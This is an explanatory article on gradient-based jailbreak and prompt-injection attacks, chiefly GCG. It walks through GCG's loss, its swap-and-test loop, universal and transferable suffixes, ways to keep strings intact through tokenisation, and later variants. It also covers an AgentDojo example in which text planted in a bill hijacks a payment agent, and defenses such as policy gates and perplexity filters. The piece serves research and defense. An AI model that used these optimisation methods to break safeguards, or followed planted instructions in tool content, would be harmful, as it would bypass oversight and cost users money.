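# Gradient-based attacks such as GCG and whether they would break permission-based defenses for AI agents

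## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and where a defense can sit

Gradient-based attacks use a language model's internal calculations, instead of clever phrasing or trial and error, to find text that makes the model produce an output the attacker has chosen. The best known is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which replaces one small piece of text at a time and keeps the replacement that makes the chosen output most likely. Researchers first used it to get chatbots to comply with harmful requests they had been trained to refuse. The same methods are also relevant to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that send email, edit files or move money. Permission-based defenses for agents assume that an attacker may well take over the model, so they use ordinary software outside the model to check which actions may run. Whether a gradient-based attack could get past that check depends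 on what the check takes as input and who writes its rules.

### Tokens, probabilities and gradients

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and special markers from a fixed list, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A program called a tokeniser first splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number on the list. Anyone trying to steer a model through text alone can do so only by changing its input tokens.

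From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token on the list as the next one. The surrounding software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole output is the product of these steps. If a model gives the first token of a two-token reply a probability of 0.5, and the second 0.1 once the first is in place, the reply as a whole has a probability of 0.05. Attackers usually work with the negative logarithm of that number, here about 3.0, and call it a loss; the likelier the output, the lower the loss. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, write the attacker's problem as

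$$x_{adv}^{*} = \arg\max_{x_{adv}} P_\theta\big(y^{*} \mid C(x_{fixed}, x_{adv})\big)$$

Here $y^{*}$ is the output the attacker wants, $x_{fixed}$ is the part of the input the attacker cannot change, $x_{adv}$ is the attacker's tokens, $C$ is the operation that inserts those tokens into the rest of the input, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

A gradient gives the rate at which a function's output would change if each of its numerical inputs changed slightly. Developers train a model by following the gradient with respect to its weights. An attacker leaves the weights unchanged and takes the gradient with respect to the input. Each token enters the model as a row of numbers, so the gradient indicates which changes to those numbers would lower the loss. But the attacker can only replace one whole token with another, so the gradient only suggests which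 replacements are worth trying, and the attacker still has to test them. Computing the gradient requires access to the weights.

### An agent pays a bill

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop an agent runs in into six steps, two of which are optional (looking up reference documents and reasoning in writing). A banking task from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for agents under attack, illustrates the other four. In this task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file from December 2023.

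1. The user's request joins the developer's instructions and the descriptions of the available tools in the model's input.
2. The model outputs a tool call: the name of the file-reading tool, with the name of the bill as its argument.
3. The software around the model runs the call and appends the text of the file to the input.
4. From this longer input the model outputs a second call, to the payment tool, with an account number and an amount.
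5. The software makes the payment and appends the confirmation, and the model tells the user that it has paid the bill.

Suppose an attacker edits the file to add an instruction to send money to a different account. (One of the attacker's goals in the same banking suite is to send as much money as possible.) The instruction enters at step 3, along with the amount due. If the model acts on it, step 4 produces a well-formed payment call with the attacker's account number. Software that runs whatever call the model outputs will run it.

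The model has little information to help it distinguish the user's request from the contents of the file. Hofer and colleagues describe how the software turns the whole exchange into one sequence of tokens, in which only special markers show where the request ends and the file begins. The model then runs the same computation over the whole sequence.

### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt that tries to make the model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In the bill example, the user is the victim and the attacker never talks to the agent. This is indirect prompt injection, because the hostile text comes in through material the agent fetches. In direct prompt injection, it comes in through the user's turn.

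Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, objected to people using the term for jailbreaking. The boundary between the two is still unclear. A survey of agent jailbreaks by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) counts an injection as a jailbreak if it gets past an explicit safety policy, but not if it merely redirects a permitted task.

The distinction matters because refusal training does little in the bill example. A bank transfer is not harmful content, and the user did ask for one. The second transfer is wrong because the wrong person asked for it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) calls prompt injection in an agent with tools "an authorization problem, not a content problem". The attacker's task also differs. A jailbreak succeeds once the model writes the forbidden text, whereas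 the hijacked payment requires a call to the right tool with the right arguments, sometimes after several earlier steps have succeeded.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, as anyone can with an open-weight model such as Qwen or Gemma. The attacker still cannot alter the copy that the victim runs. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs, which is the usual situation with a model hosted on a company's own servers. In a transfer attack, which falls between the two, the attacker optimises a string on an open model and then tries it on a closed one.

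Attackers also differ in how much they know about the victim's situation. Hofer and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows the exact task and files from one who knows only the general kind of work the agent does, and who therefore needs a string that works across many tasks. In the bill example, the first attacker knows that this customer will ask for this file, while the second knows only that some bank's assistant will open it.

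An adaptive attack is one designed or optimised against the particular defense in place, with or without gradients. A person who reads a defense's documentation and writes a message to get around it has made an adaptive attack, while a GCG string computed against an undefended model is white-box but not adaptive. Debenedetti and colleagues argued in 2024 that only adaptive attacks give a fair test, because it is extremely easy to build a weak defense that stops any one known attack. Researchers were slow to adopt adaptive testing. Of the 37 papers on prompt injection attacks that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 14 used automated optimisation, and six of those used gradients. They also found that researchers in the same period mostly tested defenses against hand-written templates.

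### How AgentDojo keeps score

AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs, has become the standard benchmark for prompt injection attacks and defenses. It simulates four settings: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Within each setting, it pairs every user task with every attacker goal. In the first version, the bank had 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals, for 144 cases. The four settings together had 97 user tasks and 629 cases. Hofer and colleagues put the number of cases at over 900 by June 2026.

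After each run, a short program checks the simulated world to see, for example, whether money reached the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, since an injection that hijacked the agent might hijack the judge as well.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes, which researchers measure both with and without an attack. When utility is measured under attack, an agent that pays the user's bill but also sends money to the attacker does not count as having completed the task.

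Neither number means much alone. An agent that refuses to call any tool has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero but is useless. A low ASR can also result from a model's incompetence. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that the weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when the injection had worked.

### Defending inside the model, and the lesson of SQL

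In-band defenses try to stop the hijack in the text itself. To protect the bill payment, a developer could run a classifier over the file to look for planted instructions, wrap the file in delimiters and tell the model to obey nothing between them, or train the model to give less weight to commands in tool results. All three rely on a model to correctly judge text that the attacker wrote. Narisetty and colleagues recount how adaptive attackers reached success rates above 90% against most of twelve published in-band defenses. Most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero.

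SQL injection, a similar problem in databases, has a cure. Many websites used to build a query in SQL, the language of databases, by pasting a visitor's input directly into the code. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL instead of a name could rewrite the query. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a web security non-profit, explains the cure, which is the parameterised query. The programmer writes the query first, with a placeholder for the name, and passes in the visitor's input after the query's structure is fixed. If the visitor types SQL, the database just searches for a customer whose name matches that text.

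The fix for SQL injection works where people use it. The US agencies CISA and the FBI issued an alert, *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), because software makers were still shipping the flaw. According to the alert, MySQL, a widely used database, has offered the fix since 2004. SQL injection ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), but it is now rare on websites, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

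The same post warns against expecting a similar fix for prompt injection. SQL has a grammar, so a database can settle which parts of a query are commands before it receives any data. A language model has no such stage. It only predicts the next token from the tokens before it, which include the contents of the bill. The markers that label the bill as a tool result are also tokens, and the model treats them as significant only because it learned to in training.

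Models are not very good at using labels to tell whose words they are reading. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role a passage belonged to, such as user, tool or the model's own reasoning. They used identical text under every label, so the classifiers could learn only from the labels. Then they took an ordinary conversation and labelled all of it as the user's words. The classifiers still gave the parts written in the style of the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this kind of confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. A model can therefore give a line in the bill some of the customer's authority because it sounds like the customer.

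A visitor's input can't change the structure of a parameterised SQL query, but changing a token in the bill can change the probability of the model's next tool call. The gradient estimates how much and in which direction. Current models lack a real internal boundary between instructions and data. Developers may yet build models that have one, since David C writes only that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

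### Defending outside the model

Even in SQL, a placeholder cannot stand in for some parts of a query, such as a table name. For these, OWASP recommends checking the input against a fixed list of legal values. Out-of-band enforcement does something similar for agents. A gate, written in ordinary code, sits between the model and the payment tool. It compares each proposed call with a policy and then runs it or blocks it.

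Suppose the policy allows the agent to read files and to pay accounts on the customer's list of existing payees. The instruction planted in the bill may still hijack the model so completely that its next call is almost certain to be a transfer to the attacker. The gate blocks the transfer because the attacker's account is not on the list. The gate's only input is the call, so rewording the bill makes no difference unless it changes the call to one the policy allows.

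The bill is also a fairly difficult case for permission-based defenses. If the supplier is new, its account number appears only in the bill, so a policy that permits the payment must rely on a file the attacker has altered. If the policy permits payments to anyone, the hijacked transfer goes through. Debenedetti and colleagues found a similar problem with a simple defense in which the model chooses its tools before reading any untrusted data and can't add others later. The attack success rate fell to 7.5%, but in 17% of the benchmark's cases, the tools required for the user's task were also enough for the attack. Permission-based defenses are also vulnerable when a language model drafts the rules or updates them during the task. If that model reads the bill, an adversarial string in the bill can affect it too.

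Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a system of that kind, in June 2026. It held against one hand-written adaptive attack aimed at the policy-writing model. They did not try an optimised white-box attack, and wrote that one "could still succeed". *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), a later adaptive test of policy enforcement, used genetic search rather than gradients to generate its injections.

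## How GCG finds an adversarial string

GCG is the usual starting point for the kind of optimised white-box attack that Narisetty and colleagues did not try on Progent. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a jailbreak. The attacker writes a request the model would normally refuse and follows it with a string of apparently meaningless tokens, 20 in the original experiments. GCG changes only the string.

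### The token-forcing loss

Let $x_{1:n}$ be the input tokens, which include the developer's instructions, the request and the adversarial string. Let $x^{*}_{n+1:n+H}$ be the $H$ tokens the attacker wants the model to output next. The token-forcing loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{*}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(x^{*}_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^{*}_{n+1:n+i-1})$$

The sum has one term for each target token. In the two-token reply from the previous section, the terms are 0.7 and 2.3, which add up to 3.0. The attacker already knows the target, so one forward pass (a single run of the model) over the input and the target together gives every term, and the model doesn't have to generate a reply.

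Zou and colleagues chose the opening of a compliant reply as the target for a jailbreak. It consists of a short phrase of agreement and a restatement of the request. They decided against using the full text of a forbidden answer for two reasons. A question usually has many acceptable answers, and the model may be very unlikely to write the one the attacker picked. An answer to one question also can't be used as the target for another. The restatement keeps the reply on the subject. If the target were just a word of agreement, the search could settle on a string containing an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke, since the model would agree to that too.

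Forcing the opening works because a model that has started to comply tends to continue. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has this training, began 96% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. The base model, without refusal training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. When they forced its replies to begin with an apology and a refusal, that share fell to 2%. When they instead started the trained models' replies with tokens from a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose quickly from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

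Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain this by the way models predict text. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that two Llama base models gave each successive token. In both refusals and harmful answers, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off at around 0.5, which is high for open-ended text. A base model can therefore finish a refusal without special training once it has the first few tokens. Because the later tokens are already fairly likely, they produce little gradient during refusal training, so the training mostly adjusts the early ones. Lyu and colleagues prove this for an idealised model that gives the later tokens probabilities near 1, well above what they measured.

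Forcing a compliant opening also changes the model's internal activity. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use this activity to tell harmful requests from safe ones, but did only slightly better than chance after the forced opening. It is less clear how far these findings apply to the newest models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes refusal training in current models as shallow, but cites 2024 work by Qi and colleagues to support this.

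If the first few tokens decide between refusing and complying, they should also be the hardest to force. In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss of individual target tokens during GCG runs and found that most of the difficulty lay in the first one. According to *AdvPrefix*, which describes a later method that picks the target phrase to suit each model, the fixed opening can also produce incomplete or unrealistic answers, and its rigid wording makes the loss harder to lower.

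An attacker who wants a tool call needs the model to get the arguments right as well as the opening, because a payment call with the wrong account number is useless. The attacker can use the whole call as the target. Or the attacker can state the account number in plain words in the planted text, use the string to start the call, and rely on the model to copy the number.

### Why the string cannot follow the gradient

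Each token's row of numbers, called its embedding, comes from a fixed table. If attackers could adjust those numbers freely, they could lower the loss by taking small steps guided by the gradient, recomputing it after each step. Zou and colleagues found attacks of this sort relatively trivial to construct. Attacks on image classifiers work in much the same way, since pixel values can change by small amounts. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) note that one gradient computation can be enough to fool an image classifier. They estimate that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than image attacks.

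The adjusted numbers almost never match any token's row in the table, so they can't be entered into a chat window or a file, which accept only text. Replacing each adjusted row with the nearest real token's row doesn't help much. An earlier method called PEZ does this repeatedly during the search, and it failed every time Zou and colleagues used it to try to make two models output exact target strings.

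An attacker cannot try every string. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama-2's, there are about $10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens. Changing one token at a time leaves about 640,000 possible swaps, since each of the 20 positions can take any of the 32,000 tokens. But testing a swap exactly takes a forward pass, and the attacker would need to test all of them again after every change.

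The gradient offers a cheap estimate instead. One can write the token at a given position as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 in the place of the current token and a 0 everywhere else. This is a one-hot vector. Multiplying it by the embedding table picks out the token's row, so the loss is a function of the one-hot vector and has a gradient with respect to it. That gradient has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, including all those currently at 0. If $g_{i,v}$ is the entry for token $v$ at position $i$, and $x_i$ is the token there now, then the estimated loss after the swap is

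$$\mathcal{L}(x_i \to v) \approx \mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) + g_{i,v} - g_{i,x_i}$$

At any one position, the last term is the same for every replacement, so the attacker can rank the replacements by $g_{i,v}$ alone. A single backward pass, which works back through the model from the loss to the input, computes $g_{i,v}$ for all 640,000 swaps.

### One step of GCG

With the settings of the 2023 experiments, each step goes as follows.

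1. Run the model forwards and backwards on the current string to get the gradient for every position and every token in the vocabulary.
2. At each of the 20 positions, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient. This leaves 5,120 swaps.
3. Make 512 copies of the string. In each copy, choose a position at random and replace its token with one drawn at random from that position's shortlist.
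4. Run a forward pass on each copy to get its exact loss.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and start again from it.

At each step, GCG therefore ranks all 640,000 swaps by their estimated effect but tests only 512 of them exactly, or 0.08%. Over 500 steps, it runs 256,000 tests, fewer than half the number needed to test every swap once. Jain and colleagues count 513,000 model evaluations for an attack optimised on two models, which matches 512 tests plus one gradient computation per step, for 500 steps on each model.

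Step 5 keeps the best copy even if it is worse than the string it replaces, so the loss can rise between steps. This occasionally helps the search escape a dead end, and the attacker can still use the best string from any step. The attacker has to recompute the gradient at every step because changing one token also changes which replacements look good at the other 19 positions.

### Why the exact test matters

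The gradient is the slope of the loss at the current token, so it can only estimate the loss after a swap to a different token. As an invented example, suppose that a token enters the model as a single number $z$ instead of thousands of numbers, and that the loss at one position is $2.5 + 0.5(z-1)^2$. The current token has $z = 0$, where the loss is 3.0 and the slope is −1. The estimated loss for a replacement token with value $z$ is then $3 - z$.

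| Token | $z$ | Estimated loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0 | | 3.00 |
| A | 2.5 | 0.50 | 3.63 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.80 | 2.52 |
| C | −1.0 | 4.00 | 4.50 |

The gradient ranks A first because A lies furthest in the downhill direction. But the curve reaches its lowest point at $z = 1$ and then climbs, so A overshoots and is worse for the attacker than the current token. B is better than the current token, though by much less than estimated. An attacker who relied on the gradient alone would choose A, so it is better to shortlist both tokens and test them, which would lead the attacker to B.

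The gradient was still useful here because it correctly ranked C last, so C didn't need to be tested. In a real model, the estimates are much noisier, and Zou and colleagues describe the gradients as highly noisy. How much they improve on guessing which swaps to test is a separate question, which matters to attackers who have to choose between white-box and black-box methods.

### HotFlip and AutoPrompt

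GCG combines earlier techniques. Its one-hot gradient comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which fooled text classifiers, such as one that sorts news stories by topic, by changing individual characters to raise the classifier's loss on the correct label. One forward and one backward pass gave an estimate for every possible change, and HotFlip relied on these estimates without testing the alternatives exactly. It could either make the change with the best estimate each time or work on several partly altered texts at once, which worked better. The second approach fooled the news classifier on more than 90% of articles, even counting only mistakes the classifier made with at least 90% confidence.

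*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) added the exact test. At each step, it picked one position, used the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens there and ran a forward pass on each. Shin and colleagues wanted to find out what a model already knew. For example, they placed a few optimised tokens between a film review and a blank, and used the words the model favoured for the blank to classify the review as positive or negative. With no further training, a model called RoBERTa got 91% of the reviews right. The same tokens had to serve for every review, an idea taken from the "universal triggers" of Wallace and colleagues (2019).

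The main difference between GCG and AutoPrompt is that AutoPrompt tests replacements at only one position per step, while GCG spreads the same number of tests across the whole string. Zou and colleagues call this a seemingly minor change but found that it had a surprisingly large effect. A likely reason is that some positions have no good replacement at a given step. If AutoPrompt picks one of them, it wastes the whole step, while GCG wastes only the few tests that fall there.

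Later attacks still use GCG's basic design. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) lists variants that change the target, the starting string or where the string is placed, and its own method also uses a GCG-style optimiser for the individual steps.

### One string for many requests and models

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's exact request needs a string that works for many. Zou and colleagues call such a string universal. To find one, they give each request its own target and minimise the sum of the losses:

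$$\min_{p} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}_j\big(x^{(j)} \,\|\, p\big)$$

Here $p$ is the shared string, $x^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th request and $\|$ means that the string follows the request. The steps are the same as before, except that the attacker sums the gradients across requests to make the shortlist and sums the exact losses to choose from it. Zou and colleagues first scaled each gradient to the same length so that one difficult request would not dominate the sum. They also found it better to start with one request and add the next only once the string worked on all the earlier ones.

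The sum can include several models as well as several requests. This is simple if the models share a tokeniser, because entry 5,000 in each gradient then refers to the same token. Embeddings don't correspond across models, so an attack that adjusts them directly can't sum gradients from several models this way.

A universal string takes more computation to find. With 25 requests in the sum, testing 512 candidates takes 12,800 forward passes per step, and twice as many with two models. But the attacker has to run the search only once and can then reuse the string.

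### Surviving the tokeniser

GCG works on token numbers, but the attacker has to deliver text. The victim's software tokenises that text again and may get different tokens from the ones the attacker optimised. Jain and colleagues give the example of "studying", which can be one token or two, "study" and "ing". If the search puts the two shorter tokens side by side, the victim's tokeniser may encode the resulting text as the single longer token, which has a different embedding and a different effect on the model.

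*Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (2024) defines a token sequence $t$ as invalid if $\text{encode}(\text{decode}(t)) \neq t$, where decoding turns tokens into text and encoding turns text into tokens. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) proves that a sequence is valid under byte-pair encoding, the most common kind of tokenisation, exactly when every neighbouring pair of tokens in it is valid. If a sequence is valid, swapping one token can therefore make it invalid only if the new token forms an invalid pair with a token next to it.

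Attackers handle this with a filter. Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, an open-source implementation of GCG, converts each candidate to text and back to tokens, and by default keeps only those that come out unchanged. The filter leaves somewhat fewer candidates to test at each step. The string's first and last tokens could still change where they meet text the attacker may not know. In the bill example, the string would also have to survive any changes the file-reading tool makes to spaces, line breaks and unusual characters.

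Jain and colleagues tested how much the exact tokens matter by randomly splitting prompts into smaller tokens. At one setting, the success rate of GCG strings fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna, an open model based on Llama. It fell from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, another open model, although Guanaco complied with about a third of the requests without any attack. The effect on a given string is hard to predict. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) found that splitting a sentence into different tokens changes the probability of a target continuation, and that the size of the change varies greatly between sentences. An attacker therefore does better to filter strings during the search than to rely on them still working after their tokens change.

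### The results of 2023

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, AdvBench, with two kinds of test. One required the model to output a particular harmful text word for word, and the other required it to make a reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful request. They ran AutoPrompt and GCG with the same string length, number of steps and number of strings tested per step. The table shows success rates in percent.

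| Test | Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | Vicuna-7B, GCG | Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt | Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text, one string each | 25 | 88 | 3 | 57 |
| Harmful request, one string each | 95 | 99 | 45 | 56 |
| One string for 25 requests | 96 | 100 | 36 | 88 |
| The same string on 100 new requests | 98 | 98 | 35 | 84 |

Vicuna was so easy to jailbreak that the choice of optimiser hardly mattered for harmful requests. The choice mattered much more on Llama-2 and when the model had to produce an exact output. On Llama-2, a string optimised for 25 requests at once did better than strings optimised for one request each, perhaps because a string that has to work for many requests can't depend on the quirks of any one of them.

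The exact-text test is the closest to forcing a tool call, because a near match counts as a failure. The target texts were 3 to 44 tokens long, averaging 16, which is about the length of a short call. But the test was easier than hijacking an agent in one respect, because the adversarial string was the entire user prompt, with no real task or pages of other material to weaken its effect.

The result that attracted the most attention was that strings optimised on some models transferred to others. Zou and colleagues optimised strings on Vicuna and Guanaco, then tested them with 388 requests on models that companies hosted themselves. At least one string worked for 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on Google's PaLM-2, 47.9% on Claude 1 and 2.1% on Claude 2. For GPT-4, they report 46.9% in their results table but 53.6% in their text. Any single string worked for at most 47.4% of requests on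 GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4. GPT-4 complied with 8% of the requests without any attack.

Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT figures overstated the method's effectiveness, since Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers and the two might share weaknesses. In one run, transfer improved during the first half of the optimisation and then declined, even though the loss on the open models was still falling slightly. One of the team also spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and the model then complied with nearly all of them. The companies have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

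### How to count a success

Zou and colleagues acknowledged that deciding whether a model made a reasonable attempt can require a human reader. Many GCG studies have used a simpler test, which counts an attack as a success if the reply contains no stock phrases of apology or refusal. This test counts gibberish, evasions and harmless answers as jailbreaks, and it misses replies that apologise and then comply.

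Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored the same GCG attacks by phrase matching and by asking GPT-4o whether the reply was harmful. On a small Qwen model, the attacks had a success rate of 93.3% by phrase matching and 62.6% by GPT-4o's judgment. On a small Llama model, the figures were 68.7% and 39.9%. Phrase matching failed altogether on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers, because its reasoning rarely contained the phrases the method looks for. GPT-4o judged 4.0% of the attacks on that model successful.

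Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist GCG better, but their evidence is thin because they tested only three models, each from a different developer. They also ran the attack for only 200 steps, with 100 candidates per step. Those 20,000 tests are less than a tenth as many as in the original GCG work, so a longer attack might have done better than 4.0%.

GCG still succeeds under stricter judging than was used in 2023. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran standard GCG on 100 AdvBench requests with GPT-4 as the judge. It succeeded on 94% of them against a Mistral model, 91% against Vicuna, 45% against Qwen2.5, 40% against Llama-2 and 11% against an early DeepSeek chat model. All five models have about seven billion weights, which is small by current standards. The rates vary so much between models that a success rate for GCG means little unless the model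 is named.

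## Later optimisers and what they improved

Panfilov, Romov and colleagues count more than 30 descendants of GCG in *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents wrote new attack algorithms. Most of these descendants were designed to fix one particular weakness in GCG.

### Noisy gradients

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, studied how errors in GCG's gradient estimates arise inside the model. Each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to its input, so the gradient passes back through the layer by two routes, one directly through the addition and the other through the computed adjustment. In most layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients from the two routes pointed in partly opposite directions, so they weakened each other. When Li and colleagues changed a token and let the change pass through only one route at a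 time, it affected the loss much more through the direct route.

They therefore halved the part of the gradient that came through the adjustments and left the exact tests unchanged. This raised the success rate on 100 AdvBench requests from 38% to 62%. Shrinking the direct part instead reduced it to zero. Adding a second technique, also borrowed from attacks on image classifiers, brought the success rate to 68%. For universal strings, the combination raised it from 27% to 60%.

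Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, smooth the gradient over time. They build each shortlist from a running average,

$$\bar{g}_t = \mu\,\bar{g}_{t-1} + (1-\mu)\,g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the new gradient and $\mu$ sets how much of the old average to keep. With $\mu = 0$, this is ordinary GCG. For single requests on Vicuna, averaging barely helped, raising success from 75% to 76% at $\mu = 0.6$. It helped more with universal strings, because their search works on one request after another and the gradient changes with the request. After 20 steps, average success rose from 38.1% to 48.6%. The evidence is fairly weak, since results at that setting varied between the five runs with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the gain on a Mistral model was only about three points.

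### One swap at a time

GCG discards 511 of its 512 tested swaps at each step, including some that were nearly as good as the best. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2024) instead takes the best seven and merges them one after another. One merged string contains only the best swap, the next contains the best two, and so on up to all seven. Swaps that help separately may not help together, so the attacker tests the merged strings too and keeps the one with the lowest loss. This adds only seven tests, and the step can't do worse than GCG's because the best single swap is among the options.

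Jia and colleagues report success rates of nearly 100% on four models. But they also changed the target phrase and started each search from a string that had worked on an easier request, so it isn't clear how much the merging contributed. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) avoids the extra tests by changing several positions at once in every candidate. This saves time, but the attacker no longer knows which swaps would have helped on their own.

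### From tokens to mixtures and back

A continuous relaxation lets the attacker follow the gradient directly for most of the search. Each position in the string holds a mixture of tokens, such as 60% of one and 40% of another, and the model receives the weighted average of their embeddings. The attacker can then lower the loss by changing the percentages in small steps. PGD (projected gradient descent), a 2024 attack of this type, takes a gradient step and then moves the result to the nearest valid mixture, in which no percentage is negative and the percentages add up to 100%.

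The mixture still has to become text. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, found that the loss rose sharply if they simply took the largest token in each mixture at the end. The optimised mixtures usually contained many tokens, so no single one was a good substitute. Their method, ADC, removes tokens gradually during the search. After each step, it keeps only the largest $S$ shares at each position, with

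$$S = e^{w}$$

where $w$ is the number of target tokens the model still gets wrong. With ten wrong, $S$ is about 22,000, which is hardly a restriction. With one wrong, $S$ is about 2.7, so in a string of 20 positions, 14 keep three tokens and six keep two. Once the model gets every target token right, $S$ is 1 and each position holds one real token. The limit therefore tightens only as fast as the attack can tolerate.

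Hu and colleagues ran 16 ADC searches in parallel using slightly less computation than one standard GCG run. ADC succeeded 26.5% of the time against a version of the Zephyr model trained to resist GCG-style attacks, while earlier token-level attacks had almost no success.

*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) uses a falling temperature instead. Each token at a position has a score, and the temperature determines how strongly the mixture favours the highest-scoring token. For two tokens with scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 2 gives shares of 62% and 38%, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the first token over 99.9%. The search starts at a high temperature, with broad mixtures, and lowers it until each mixture is almost a single token. It also adds random noise to the scores so that it doesn't settle too early. The method ran 33 times faster than GCG with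 a higher success rate, although larger models resisted it with the amount of computation available.

Hu and colleagues had deliberately avoided converting scores to shares in this way, because once a token's share is close to zero, so is the gradient for its score, and the search can hardly bring the token back. ADC adjusts the shares directly, so a token it has removed can return at the next step.

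### Fixed placement

Eddoubi and colleagues, whose results for standard GCG appear in the previous section, also optimised strings to go before the request instead of after it. This worked better on Qwen2.5 (60% against 45%) and worse on Mistral (71% against 94%). They then moved finished strings to the other end of the request without optimising them again. On Vicuna, strings optimised for the front succeeded on 83% of requests in that position, and on 99% if the attacker could try both positions. The gain was sometimes larger when strings were transferred to a different model. Strings optimised on Llama-2 to follow the request worked on Vicuna 24% of the time in that position and 73% when either position counted. Some of these gains may come from having two tries.

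*SlotGCG* (2026) also inserts adversarial tokens inside the request. To choose the positions, it puts a probe token into every gap between the request's tokens, scores the gaps and selects those where adversarial tokens seem likely to have the most effect.

In the bill example, the attacker can put adversarial tokens before, after or within the planted instruction. A test that tries only one position may miss the one that works.

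### Perplexity filters and readable attacks

GCG strings look like gibberish, which makes them easy to detect. A common measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. For a text of $L$ tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i} \log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})\right)$$

where $t_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $t_i$. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. If it gives every token one in 10,000, the perplexity is 10,000. A perplexity filter rejects any input above a threshold.

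Filters that reject improbable text vary in how well they stop GCG. When Zhang and Wei put one in front of Vicuna, the success rate of GCG's universal strings fell from 72.7% to 28.0%. For the version of GCG with momentum, it fell only from 86.1% to 76.0%, apparently because the smoother search found less improbable strings. In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) set the threshold so that the filter would reject the most improbable 10% of ordinary chat prompts. GCG then failed completely on all four of their models, including two on which it had succeeded 69% and 77% of the time. But rejecting that many legitimate prompts would disrupt normal use. The problem might be worse for an agent, since bills and spreadsheets are full of account numbers and codes that a model can't predict either.

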